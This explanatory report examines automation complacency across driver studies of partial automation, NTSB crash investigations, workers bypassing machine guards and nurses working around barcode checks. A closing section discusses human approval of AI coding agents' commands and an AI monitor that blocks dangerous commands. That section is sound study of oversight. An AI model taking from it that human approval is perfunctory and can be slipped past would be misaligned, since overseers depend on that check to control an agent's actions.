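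The reminders did little to bring drivers' eyes back to the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. The figure fell during the reminder because it appeared on the central display and drivers looked there. Activities unrelated to driving took up 26% of their time before the reminder and 23% after it, so a typical driver apparently glanced at the screen, nudged the wheel and continued as before.

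This pattern may still be safer than the one in week 1, because longer lapses of attention carry more risk and the longest ones, which led to escalation, became less common. But IIHS notes that short lapses could become so frequent that the attention between them does little for safety. The study can't show which effect is larger, because the researchers examined only the seconds around each alert, not whole trips.

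### Three groups of Volvo drivers

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) used more continuous video. They lent two 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, which controls steering and speed but requires the driver to keep hold of the wheel. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the volunteers into three groups by the version they drove.

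The table shows how much of their highway time drivers spent on activities that occupied their eyes and hands, such as holding a phone, eating or grooming. Each cell gives the figure for the first two weeks, then the last two.

| Group | No automation | Adaptive cruise control alone | Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17, original software (10 drivers) | 12%, 17% | 8%, 10% | 6%, 19% | 1.6, 1.0 |
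| 2017–18, steering updated (10 drivers) | 13%, 10% | 15%, 16% | 7%, 25% | 2.4, 0.6 |
| 2018–19, steering and reminders updated (9 drivers) | 15%, 19% | 19%, 18% | 32%, 34% | 18.0, 7.9 |

Drivers in the two earlier groups started out less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. In the second half of the month, their distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. The 2018–19 drivers were distracted about a third of the time throughout the month.

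These large increases come from very little driving, as the last column shows. The 20 people in the earlier groups used Pilot Assist for a combined hour and 36 minutes in the last two weeks. The 25% for the 2017–18 drivers amounts to about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on things like eating and grooming, so one or two drivers eating a meal could account for much of it. The overall increase in the 2016–17 group was not statistically significant.

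Changes in who used the system may have exaggerated the trend. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers tried Pilot Assist cautiously and then gave it up. If so, more of the later use came from drivers who were comfortable with it, and average distraction could rise even if nobody changed their behaviour.

The 2018–19 group provides far more data, with 26 hours of Pilot Assist use. In the first two weeks, these drivers' odds of being distracted were more than twice as high with Pilot Assist as without it. In the last two weeks, the difference was smaller and no longer significant, partly because the drivers had also become more distracted without automation.

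It isn't clear why these drivers were distracted so early. They had newer software, and they did more than twice as much highway driving as either of the other groups because the researchers had changed whom they recruited. In training, the researchers had stressed the system's limits to the earlier volunteers, but they stressed its benefits to the 2018–19 group and demonstrated it before letting them drive. Any of these changes could have made drivers relax sooner.

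### Cruise control without steering

Adaptive cruise control leaves the steering to the driver, so comparing it with Pilot Assist can show whether automated steering adds to the distraction.

An earlier IIHS study, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), originally compared ten Volvo drivers with ten drivers of a Range Rover Evoque, which had only adaptive cruise control. IIHS later found errors in the labelling of the Volvo video and corrected the results. The researchers also dropped the Evoque data, which had not gone through the same checks. In the corrected version, the Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

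These ten people are the same 2016–17 group, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In the later analysis by Reagan and colleagues, the figure of 17 compares Pilot Assist with unassisted driving at the end of the month. The odds of driving with both hands off were about ten times as high at the end of the month as at the beginning. The drivers had both hands off for 0.5% of their Pilot Assist time at first and 6.2% later, a large increase but still a small share of the time.

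The best comparison comes from the 2018–19 drivers, who spent almost 16 hours using adaptive cruise control alone. They were distracted 18% to 19% of that time, about the same as without automation and well below the 32% to 34% with Pilot Assist. This fits the explanation that people who have to steer need to keep looking at the road. But these drivers chose which system to use, and may have saved Pilot Assist for easier stretches of road.

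### Does the automation cause the distraction?

As in the survey of owners, these drivers chose when to switch the automation on, so the comparisons can't isolate its effect. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) designed a study to address this problem. Volunteers commuted for six to eight weeks in one of five partly automated cars, and one day a week the researchers told them not to use the automation. The researchers could then compare automated trips with similar trips that drivers made manually because they were told to.

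Listening to the radio was the only activity that increased with the automation. AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023), a report on the same project with 30 drivers, adds that other activities became more common over the weeks with or without automation. The drivers may simply have become comfortable in an unfamiliar car. Mueller and colleagues' Autopilot drivers were also new to the car, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the car's effects from Autopilot's.

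This is the strongest evidence against blaming the automation, because the control day addresses a weakness that the MIT studies share. It doesn't rule out a moderate effect, which a study of 30 drivers across five models might miss. Drivers also received more warnings from the automation as they gained experience, much as the Autopilot drivers did. Cooper and colleagues interpret this as a sign that drivers had become more relaxed about supervising the automation.

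Results from larger studies also conflict. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* followed 120 drivers for four weeks each and found no link between using the automation and doing other things at the wheel. But the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) analysed two other studies and found that drivers who had used such systems before were almost twice as likely to be distracted when the systems were on. Four weeks may be too short for some drivers to develop the habits of people who own a car with such a system.

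The most recent analysis, *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026), combined four naturalistic driving datasets, two of them from drivers experienced with Level 2 systems. Drivers did things other than driving more often, and for a larger share of the time, when the automation was on than when it was available but off. That comparison again depends on when drivers chose to switch it on. It is fairly well established that people are more distracted while using partial automation, but much less certain how much of the difference the automation causes.

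### Cars that watch the driver's eyes

The Autopilot and Volvo findings come from cars that monitored drivers only through the steering wheel. Many newer cars use a camera to check where the driver is looking, and some let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

Drivers seem to adapt to cameras too. Pnina Gershon, a researcher on both the Autopilot and Volvo studies, describes "check behaviors" in the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026). These are brief glances at the road, or touches of the wheel, that satisfy the monitoring system without fully restoring the driver's attention. Gershon gives no figures for how common they are. A glance at the road is more useful than a touch of the wheel because the driver might notice a hazard.

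Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page supporting the company's request for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), has figures from a much larger fleet. Tesla counted 513 million lane changes by the system in North America, where the car monitors drivers partly by camera. In 2.5% of them, the driver had received a monitoring warning in the previous seven seconds. Tesla presents this as evidence that drivers are highly attentive.

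The 2.5% figure sounds low mainly because seven seconds is short. If lane changes happen at typical moments, a warning in 2.5% of seven-second periods means roughly one every five minutes. Autopilot drivers in the MIT study got one about every three minutes at highway speed. The two systems warn drivers for different reasons, so the comparison is crude, but it doesn't suggest that inattention has disappeared. Warning counts also don't show whether a driver watches the road continuously or looks up just in time.

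A month-by-month study like the one for Autopilot, following drivers new to a car that monitors them by camera, would show whether warnings rise and escalations fall in the same way. Tesla's totals combine new and experienced drivers, so they can't show how anyone's behaviour changes with practice.

### From distraction to danger

The volunteers were probably more careful than owners are, because they were driving a borrowed car and knew that cameras were filming them. Their training may have had the same effect. Even so, one driver had 12 lockouts on camera. The results are also less reliable because the researchers couldn't tell where drivers were looking in about a third of the clips of first-stage reminders and in 11 of the 16 lockouts, partly because of darkness and sunglasses. The study therefore provides little evidence about driving at night, when tired drivers may be most tempted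 to rely on the car.

The software is also old. The Teslas ran 12 versions during the study, all from 2021 and 2022, and the Volvos date from 2017. The exact rates don't apply to cars on sale today. Drivers' tendency to learn what satisfies an attention monitor is more likely to persist in newer cars. It may even extend to other machines that require a periodic sign of attention, although these studies tested only cars.

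More distraction also doesn't necessarily mean more danger. According to IIHS, looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash, but the risk may differ when the car is steering and braking. Reagan and colleagues say that, all else being equal, doing something else at the wheel should be safer with the automation on, though nobody has demonstrated this. The benefit could disappear if drivers look away much more often because the automation is on.

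Measuring automation's effect on crashes directly would take far more driving. NHTSA recorded five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes in 216,585 miles, and found no statistical relationship between the rate of these events and the use of automation. At the average rate for the whole study, the 70,384 miles driven with automated steering and speed control would include about 23 events, too few to detect a modest increase or decrease in risk.

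## Crash investigations and the dispute over blame

Researchers who film ordinary driving see plenty of inattention but very few crashes, while crash investigators start with a crash and work backwards to what the driver and the car were doing. The most detailed American reports on partial automation come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that determines the causes of accidents and recommends changes but can't order carmakers to make them. It doesn't assign legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

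### What investigators can recover

Nearly all new cars have an event data recorder, which saves speed, braking and similar measurements from the seconds around a crash. But most of these recorders don't store whether partial automation was on, according to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a report on a fatal crash in Mountain View, California. Investigators need the manufacturer's own log to find that out. Tesla's cars kept a continuous log on a memory card, which recorded the steering angle, pedal use, the state of Autopilot and any turning force on the steering wheel.

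Investigators may need the manufacturer's help to read such a log. After a 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, only Tesla had the software to retrieve the data, as NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) explains. Investigators therefore depended on the company whose product they were examining. In the Mountain View case, NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation after the company released details of the driver's actions, according to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating* (2018).

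The alert history shows when the car alerted the driver and whether the driver responded. It doesn't show where the driver was looking, and Tesla told the NTSB that the wheel sensor sometimes misses a light touch. Phone records can show calls, texts and the amount of data used, and diagnostic files on the phone may show which app was open on the screen. Neither can prove that the driver was looking at the phone.

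Only the drivers can explain what they were thinking, but many of them died, and survivors' accounts can mislead. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that he was using the car's automated driving technology (ABC News, *Top auto regulator opens special probe*, 2026). In July, the NTSB reported that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the self-driving feature (Scripps News, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026). This matched what local police had found (McClenagan, *Preliminary NTSB findings*, 2026).

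The driver's statement may have been true, since a driver can override a feature that is switched on. The accelerator data don't show that the automation failed or that the driver trusted it too much, though anyone relying on his statement alone might have drawn either conclusion. The data also don't explain why he pressed the pedal.

### Mountain View, 2018

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, received his Tesla Model X in November 2017. His wife told NTSB investigators that she remembered someone telling him to keep his hands on the wheel when using Autopilot. He watched YouTube videos about the system and belonged to a Facebook group for owners, so he was probably better informed than most drivers.

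Huang's route to work followed US Highway 101 past an exit on the left. A widening triangle of pavement, not meant for traffic, separated the exit lane from his lane and ended at a concrete barrier. His family and a friend said Autopilot had steered towards this triangle many times. Investigators checked 15 days of morning commutes and found two likely examples, on February 27 and March 19, 2018. Both times Huang had his hands on the wheel and steered back within two seconds. On March 19 he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

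The log had no location data, so investigators inferred the place from Huang's routine. On each of the four mornings before the crash, a strategy game was active on his phone during his commute while Autopilot was on. One of those mornings was March 19, when he had a near miss on the same drive. His wife said that he loved playing games on his phone but never did so while driving.

On Friday, March 23, Huang dropped his son at preschool and set off for work. Autopilot was on for the last 19 minutes of the 28-minute drive. It showed two reminders to hold the wheel, one of which escalated to an audible alert, but none in the last 15 minutes. During that time he took his hands off the wheel for more than ten seconds several times. The software allowed drivers to keep their hands off the wheel for up to three minutes when the car was following another vehicle on a highway.

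| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | The car followed another vehicle at about 65 miles an hour, 83 feet behind it |
| 5.9 seconds | Autopilot steered left towards the triangle, 560 feet from the barrier, and the sensor detected no hands on the wheel |
| 3.9 seconds | With no vehicle detected ahead, the car began to accelerate from 62 miles an hour towards its set speed of 75 |
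| Impact | The car hit the barrier at 71 miles an hour, without a collision warning and without any braking or steering by Huang |

The game was open in the foreground on Huang's phone at the time. In the last 11.5 minutes, the phone used an average of 204 kilobytes of data a minute, close to the 200 that online gaming typically uses. Investigators couldn't establish whether he was holding the phone, but he had a clear view of the barrier and did nothing to avoid it. The NTSB concluded that the game had most likely distracted him.

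According to NTSB, the probable cause was that Autopilot steered into the triangle because of its limitations, and that Huang failed to respond because he was distracted and relied too much on the system. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers contributed. A collapsible cushion normally protected cars from the end of the barrier, but a Toyota Prius had crushed it 11 days earlier. The highway patrol hadn't reported the damage, and the state hadn't yet replaced the cushion. The Prius driver had hit it at more than 75 miles an hour and survived. NTSB concluded that Huang most likely would have survived too if the cushion had been working.

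"Overreliance" fits Huang's behavior better than his beliefs. He knew from experience that Autopilot could fail at this place, so he would have learned little from a warning about its limits. He may have expected to catch the error again, as he had on March 19, which would be misplaced confidence in himself rather than in the car. Or he may have meant to watch that stretch and lost track of where he was while playing. The records fit both explanations, but they show that a near miss frightening enough to text a friend about didn't keep him attentive for the rest of the week.

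### Williston, 2016

The driver killed near Williston had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip. In that time the wheel sensor detected his hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB. The car showed him seven visual warnings, six of which were followed by a chime. He apparently touched the wheel briefly after each warning and then let go, much like the volunteers in the month-long study of Autopilot. He may also have touched the wheel at other times too lightly for the sensor to detect.

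A truck then turned left across the highway. The Tesla passed under its trailer at 74 miles an hour without braking, and neither Autopilot nor the car's collision-avoidance systems responded to the truck. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed the truck driver's failure to yield first, then the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation.

Investigators had much less evidence of what this driver was doing than they later had for Huang. They found no sign that he was using a phone or laptop, but crash damage made the tests of his phone and one of his laptops inconclusive. He had eight speeding violations in about five years, the most recent for driving 64 miles an hour in a 35 zone. His willingness to take risks may therefore have had little to do with Autopilot.

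The road had intersections and driveways, but the manual restricted automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps. NTSB concluded that the driver "either did not know of or did not heed" the manual. The difference matters for prevention because clearer instructions could help only a driver who didn't know the rule.

### The Ford BlueCruise crashes, 2024

Both Teslas monitored the driver through the steering wheel, which NTSB considered a poor measure of attention. Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on certain highways, uses a camera to follow the driver's eyes and head. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes, eight days apart, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at more than 70 miles an hour at night. Three people in the other cars died, and both Ford drivers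 had minor injuries.

In the San Antonio, Texas, crash, the driver repeatedly looked away from the road, probably at the navigation screen. Ford's system treated drivers as distracted only after they had looked away continuously for more than five seconds, and a brief glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could therefore look at the screen most of the time without setting off an alert. At the speed of this crash, a car travels about 550 feet in five seconds.

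In the Philadelphia crash, the driver was probably using a phone. The camera system couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, so she could have used one without triggering an alert. She had also drunk alcohol, may have been further impaired by cannabis, and was driving at 72 miles an hour in a work zone with a limit of 45. The NTSB also cited overreliance, but with so many other factors it is hard to know how much difference the automation made. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to Newsday.

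In both cases, a car just ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped vehicles, although in Philadelphia that car then lost control and hit a barrier. A driver who saw the stopped vehicles in time could therefore have avoided them, but with difficulty.

The Ford drivers may also have expected the car to stop. Above 65 miles an hour, the cruise control did not slow the car for a vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving. Ford chose this design because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars, and braking for them could endanger the traffic behind. The manual warned that cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system but didn't mention this limit. A driver whose car had slowed smoothly behind moving traffic for months would have had little reason to suspect it.

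The NTSB recommended that Ford change its monitoring to add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and alert drivers early enough to limit how long they look away. It also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to restrict speeding. It wants NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, to require effective driver monitoring and better crash data for all new cars with partial automation. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing these systems.

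Ford said it would consider the recommendations seriously and pointed out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", the broadcaster KTVZ reported. That doesn't answer the NTSB's main criticism, that the design let drivers stop paying attention even when the system worked as Ford intended.

### Videos of sleeping drivers

Most lapses of attention don't end in a crash, so investigators never examine them, but some appear in online videos. By September 2026, NBC News had found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois cited the count in a letter to the Transportation Secretary, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with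 the cabin camera blocked, or with sunglasses or a hat interfering with it. Tesla has said that its systems require "fully attentive" drivers, and in 2023 it recalled about 2 million cars to improve its checks on attention.

The videos support the interviews in which drivers admitted nodding off, but they can't show how common this is. Someone has to notice a sleeping driver, film them and post the video, and a driver with closed eyes may be joking. The 17 videos from 2026 may reflect more sleeping, more Teslas or more people looking for something to film. A video from the next lane can't show what alerts the car was giving, or even whether the automation was on.

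### Warnings and foreseeable misuse

Manufacturers argue that they told drivers what to do. The Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about the limits of Autopilot's features. Before using automatic steering, drivers had to accept a notice that it did not make the car autonomous, and each time they switched Autopilot on, they got a message to keep their hands on the wheel. After Huang's death, Tesla said the crash could have happened only if he "was not paying attention to the road", according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. Tesla told the NTSB that "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment" for Autopilot.

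Much of this is true of Huang. He knew the rule, had seen Autopilot steer towards the barrier, and could easily have put the phone down. If he had hit the barrier in an ordinary car while playing a game, few people would have blamed the manufacturer.

Critics reply that a warning is a weak defence if the company can predict that drivers will ignore it. The NTSB cited the research on complacency, which implies that drivers will sometimes stop paying attention whatever the manual says. It said that Tesla had created "a system designed to fail" by relying on drivers to be attentive and to choose suitable roads. Mukherjee and colleagues describe an imbalance in which drivers carry the legal and moral responsibility for a system whose limits the company sets. They add that drivers get little training and that marketing, including product names, can mislead them.

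Events since the Williston crash strengthen the argument that the misuse was foreseeable. In 2017 NTSB asked six carmakers to limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for. Five described steps they were taking, but Tesla did not. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. That highway had more than 34 side roads and driveways within five miles. When NTSB asked Tesla for any studies of how drivers behaved with Autopilot on, the company's lawyer replied, "we don't have any data analysis on user habits", although the cars' logs contained much of the information needed for such a study.

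One objection is that almost any misuse is foreseeable. Every carmaker knows that some customers will text or speed, and phone use was a factor in crashes that killed 434 people in the United States in 2017. The NTSB accepts part of this point, since it asked phone manufacturers to disable distracting functions in moving cars and urged Apple to ban its employees from using phones at the wheel. But partial automation lets drivers neglect the wheel for longer before anything goes wrong. The Williston driver went almost six minutes without the sensor detecting his hands, whereas a driver who let go of the wheel in an ordinary car would have left the road within seconds.

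That a misuse was foreseeable also doesn't mean a particular safeguard would have worked. After the Mountain View crash, Tesla shortened the delay before its hands-off alerts, but at highway speeds it was still at least ten seconds. Autopilot had begun steering towards the barrier less than six seconds before impact. Earlier reminders might have discouraged Huang from playing the game at all, or he might have learned to nudge the wheel between turns in the game. A camera that recognised the phone would have addressed the problem more directly.

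Much of the dispute is about responsibility rather than facts. Tesla and NTSB agreed that Huang wasn't watching the road. Tesla blamed the driver, while NTSB considered his inattention both his own failure and a predictable result of the design. Responsibility can be shared, and a Miami jury explicitly divided it in another case in August 2025.

The case, Benavides v. Tesla, concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge refused Tesla's request to overturn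 the verdict or order a new trial.

McGee had his foot on the accelerator. Tesla argued that this overrode the cruise control and made him solely responsible, but the jury disagreed. So evidence that a driver was pressing the pedal, as in Katy, can show who was controlling the speed without establishing who was to blame. Another jury, though, could weigh similar facts differently.

### Why crash cases cannot give a rate

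Investigations can't establish a crash rate because they provide neither a count of crashes nor the number of miles driven. The NTSB examines a few selected crashes in detail. NHTSA has opened many more special investigations, 46 in a decade for Teslas using driver assistance or self-driving technology, according to ABC News. These cases are also selected, and a crash can qualify before anyone knows whether the automation played a part.

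Manufacturers must report certain crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, but they don't always find out about them. NTSB found that Ford's data collection didn't transmit direct evidence of a crash, such as an airbag deploying. Carmakers also differed in how many crashes they reported and where they got their information, so NHTSA's data are probably incomplete. A company that monitors its cars closely may seem to have more crashes than one that rarely learns of them.

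The lack of mileage data is just as serious. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report both crashes and miles driven with automation on, and three years later it classified the response as unacceptable. Crash rates based on all miles can't replace that data. Mukherjee and colleagues cite an analysis by the car-search site iSeeCars, which found that Tesla had the highest rate of any brand, at 5.6 fatal crashes per billion miles. That rate combines driving with and without Autopilot, and it also reflects who buys Teslas and how they drive.

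Even with both counts, the figure would mean little without a comparison. The crash cushion at Mountain View had needed repair more than twice as often as any other at a left exit in its highway district. Drivers had hit it at least five times in the three years before Huang did, and another driver hit it two months later. People can evidently crash there without Autopilot. To find out whether Autopilot made that stretch more dangerous, researchers would need to know how many cars passed it with the system on and how many with it off.

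Crash reports can't show how much inattention raises the risk either, even if nearly every driver in them was inattentive. Let c be the share of crashes in which the driver was inattentive and f the share of all automated driving in which drivers are inattentive. Inattention then multiplies the risk of a crash by

c(1 − f) / [f(1 − c)]

Suppose drivers were inattentive in 90% of the crashes that happened with the automation on. If drivers are inattentive for 10% of the time they use the automation, inattention makes a crash 81 times as likely. If they are inattentive half the time, it makes a crash 9 times as likely, and if they are inattentive 90% of the time, it makes no difference. Investigators can estimate the share of crashes that involved inattention from crash records, but they need data from drivers who didn't crash to estimate how much of the time drivers are inattentive.

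The same problem affects claims about whether automation prevents crashes. Claims Journal ran an April 2026 story headlined "Hands-Free Driving Systems Do Not Improve Safety, NTSB Says". The two Ford crashes can't establish that, because no agency investigates the crashes that BlueCruise may have prevented, for example by keeping a tired driver from drifting into the next lane.

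## Records from factories, hospitals and AI software

Drivers who look away from the road mostly do it for their own benefit. In a factory or a hospital, an employer may also gain when someone skips a safety step, and the step can make the job slower or even impossible. Workplace records therefore help show whether people ignore a rule because they feel safe or because following it is too burdensome, which is hard to tell in cars.

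### How often workers bypass machine guards

Many industrial machines have a switch that stops the machine when someone opens its door. A worker can defeat the switch by removing it, wiring around it or plugging in a spare key so that the machine registers the door as closed. The spare key works much like the tungsten bar that R044 fixed to a Tesla's steering wheel.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed 940 people for Germany's accident insurers (*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, 2006). About 65% were inspectors or company safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that workers had permanently or temporarily bypassed just under 37% of the protective devices on machines. The company safety specialists estimated just under a third.

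The insurers' research institute asked 839 people a similar question between 2020 and 2022. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that workers had defeated guards on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and 17.2% temporarily.

The figures of 37% and 27% do not establish that bypassing fell, because the first survey covered devices in metalworking companies and the second covered machines in many industries. The second survey's estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6% of machines. A machine with several guards counts as bypassed if a worker defeats any one of them, so the share of machines should normally be higher than the share of devices. The 39.6% could therefore reflect either a decline since 2006 or no change. About 57% of respondents to the second survey thought that bypassing had become less common over ten years, and 19% thought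 it had become more common.

Both surveys collected opinions and did not count bypassed guards. The later one also recruited people through safety trade fairs, seminars and social media, which probably attracted those who already saw bypassing as a problem.

### Why they do it

When Apfeld and colleagues asked why people bypass guards, 43% of the answers concerned time or output. Respondents mentioned saving time 353 times, about twice as often as ignoring, underestimating or not knowing the danger (179).

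The researchers also collected details of 202 machines on which inspectors had found a bypassed guard or a worker had pointed one out. When asked how the bypass helped the operator, respondents gave faster or more productive work in about a quarter of their answers, and a better view of the work in a similar share. Where workers had bypassed a guard to run the machine automatically or to set it up, about 30% to 40% of the machines offered no safe alternative for doing the task.

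A worker may have to watch a cutting tool while adjusting it, even though the guard blocks the view. That worker may know exactly how dangerous the tool is, and more warnings wouldn't make the adjustment easier.

The task may have justified bypassing a guard, but it didn't usually justify leaving it bypassed afterwards. In 69% of the cases where workers had bypassed a guard for a particular task, they left it that way when the machine went back to automatic running. They could have restored it quickly in more than 90% of cases.

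Workers also bypass some kinds of guard much more than others. In the later survey, 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as doors with switches. Only 15% said this of protective devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone breaks a beam of light. Light barriers are more convenient because they don't block the view or need opening and closing. If workers bypassed guards mainly because they thought the machines were harmless, they should have bypassed both kinds about equally. But light barriers are also harder to defeat, so convenience may not explain the whole difference.

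### Operators feel safe, and inspectors disagree

Nearly 90% of the operators in the 2006 study knew that they were working on a machine with a bypassed guard, but only 7% felt unsafe and more than 80% did not. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators rated the danger from the bypass at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. More than half of the inspectors and specialists rated the danger high or very high, compared with 9% of the operators.

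Apfeld and colleagues attribute this gap to experience. They say users go from "nothing has happened a thousand times" to "nothing ever happens". Tesla drivers drew the same conclusion from months without a crash, but one machine's accident-free record is weak evidence for it.

The study assumes that the inspectors' rating is roughly correct. Inspectors hear about the worst accidents and rarely about the years without any, so they may overestimate the danger. Still, these 202 machines had already had 27 accidents and 13 near misses. Not all of them were due to the bypassed guard, but they make it hard to believe that the danger was very low.

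Some operators also seem to have accepted the risk knowingly. About 29% said they were willing to take a higher risk of an accident and considered themselves brave. Nearly a third said the machine needed no guard. Training might change the minds of operators who see no need for a guard, but those willing to take a higher risk already claim to know about it.

Bypassing a machine's guard differs from overtrusting a partly automated car, because the guard does none of the operator's work. An operator who disables it may be underestimating the machine's danger or overestimating their own ability to keep clear of it, as drivers do when they assume they can always take over in time.

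### Managers who know

Managers often know about the bypassing. In 2006, 60% of operators said that their company tolerated it, and 14% said that the company expected it of them. On ten of the 202 machines, the supplier had provided a way to defeat the guard, such as a key or a code. In the later survey, 51% of respondents knew of a case where a superior was aware of a defeated guard, and only 17% could rule it out. A bypassed guard can come to seem normal when nobody objects for years, much as damaged seals did before the Challenger accident.

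Bypassing was also more common where superiors tolerated it. Respondents from those companies estimated that workers had defeated guards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. The accident rate was about twice as high, at 36.8% compared with 17.9%. This doesn't prove that tolerance causes accidents, because superiors sometimes learn about a bypassed guard through an accident. Respondents who know their company well will also have heard about more accidents and more tolerated bypassing.

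EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item about the later survey, puts the number of injuries from bypassed guards in Germany at about 10,000 a year. That figure is probably a rough estimate, because Apfeld and colleagues found that the accident statistics had no code for bypassing.

### Barcode checks in hospitals

Unlike a factory worker who bypasses a machine guard and usually risks their own hands, a nurse who skips a medication check puts a patient at risk. In hospitals that use barcode checks, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving it, and a computer compares them with the prescription.

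Koppel, Wetterneck and Telles (2008), in *Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems*, studied how hospital staff get around barcode checks on medicines. They observed nurses, interviewed staff, took part in a hospital's own analysis of what could go wrong, and examined logs of staff overriding the system. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause. In one group of workarounds, staff skipped a step. Patient Safety Solutions lists examples from this group, including not scanning the patient, not scanning the medicine and not reading an alert.

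Many causes of the workarounds were unrelated to nurses' attitudes toward safety. Some patients and medicines had no barcode, some medicines had several, and sometimes another label covered the barcode. Scanning could also mean waking a patient to reach the wristband before giving medicine through a drip. Koppel and colleagues blamed most workarounds on poorly designed procedures and recommended that hospitals make it easier to follow the rule than to break it.

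People can skip a safety check without overtrusting the system. A nurse may have complete confidence in the scanner but not use it, because the patient is asleep and the nurse knows who they are. The nurse is usually right about that, but the scan also checks the medicine, and knowing the patient doesn't prevent the nurse from picking up the wrong bag.

A nurse who overtrusts the scanner might scan everything and then give whatever the computer accepts without reading the label. If the pharmacy had attached the wrong barcode, this nurse would probably miss it, but would not appear in a count of workarounds. A log of broken rules can therefore include many people who don't overtrust the machine and leave out some who do.

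Overridden alerts are just as hard to interpret. The log would look the same whether a nurse had stopped reading alerts, perhaps because so many are false alarms, or had read the alert and known why it didn't apply to the patient.

The counts also don't measure how often nurses used each workaround, so a few of the 31 causes could arise daily and many only rarely. The study is from 2008, and hospitals have had many years to improve their labels and scanners. It is still good evidence that a rule can be so awkward that conscientious people break it.

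### Approving what an AI agent does

AI coding agents are more like partly automated cars than guards or scanners are, because the machine does the work and a person is supposed to supervise it. Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, by default it showed a permission prompt before each file change and each command.

Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic says a rate this high suggests that many users accept prompts without reading them.

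The approval rate alone can't establish that. If 97% of the commands are harmless and useful, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of all commands. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. People may reject a plan because they want something else, but the comparison still suggests that users read a proposal when it affects what they will get.

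A better test is whether people notice a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, which changed the text of one permission prompt during a coding session to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second AI system checks actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in a test environment with no files of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than people at their own computers. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to make auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be more convincing. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss more than half.

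Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like complacency building up within a few hours. Part of the drop could also be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt.

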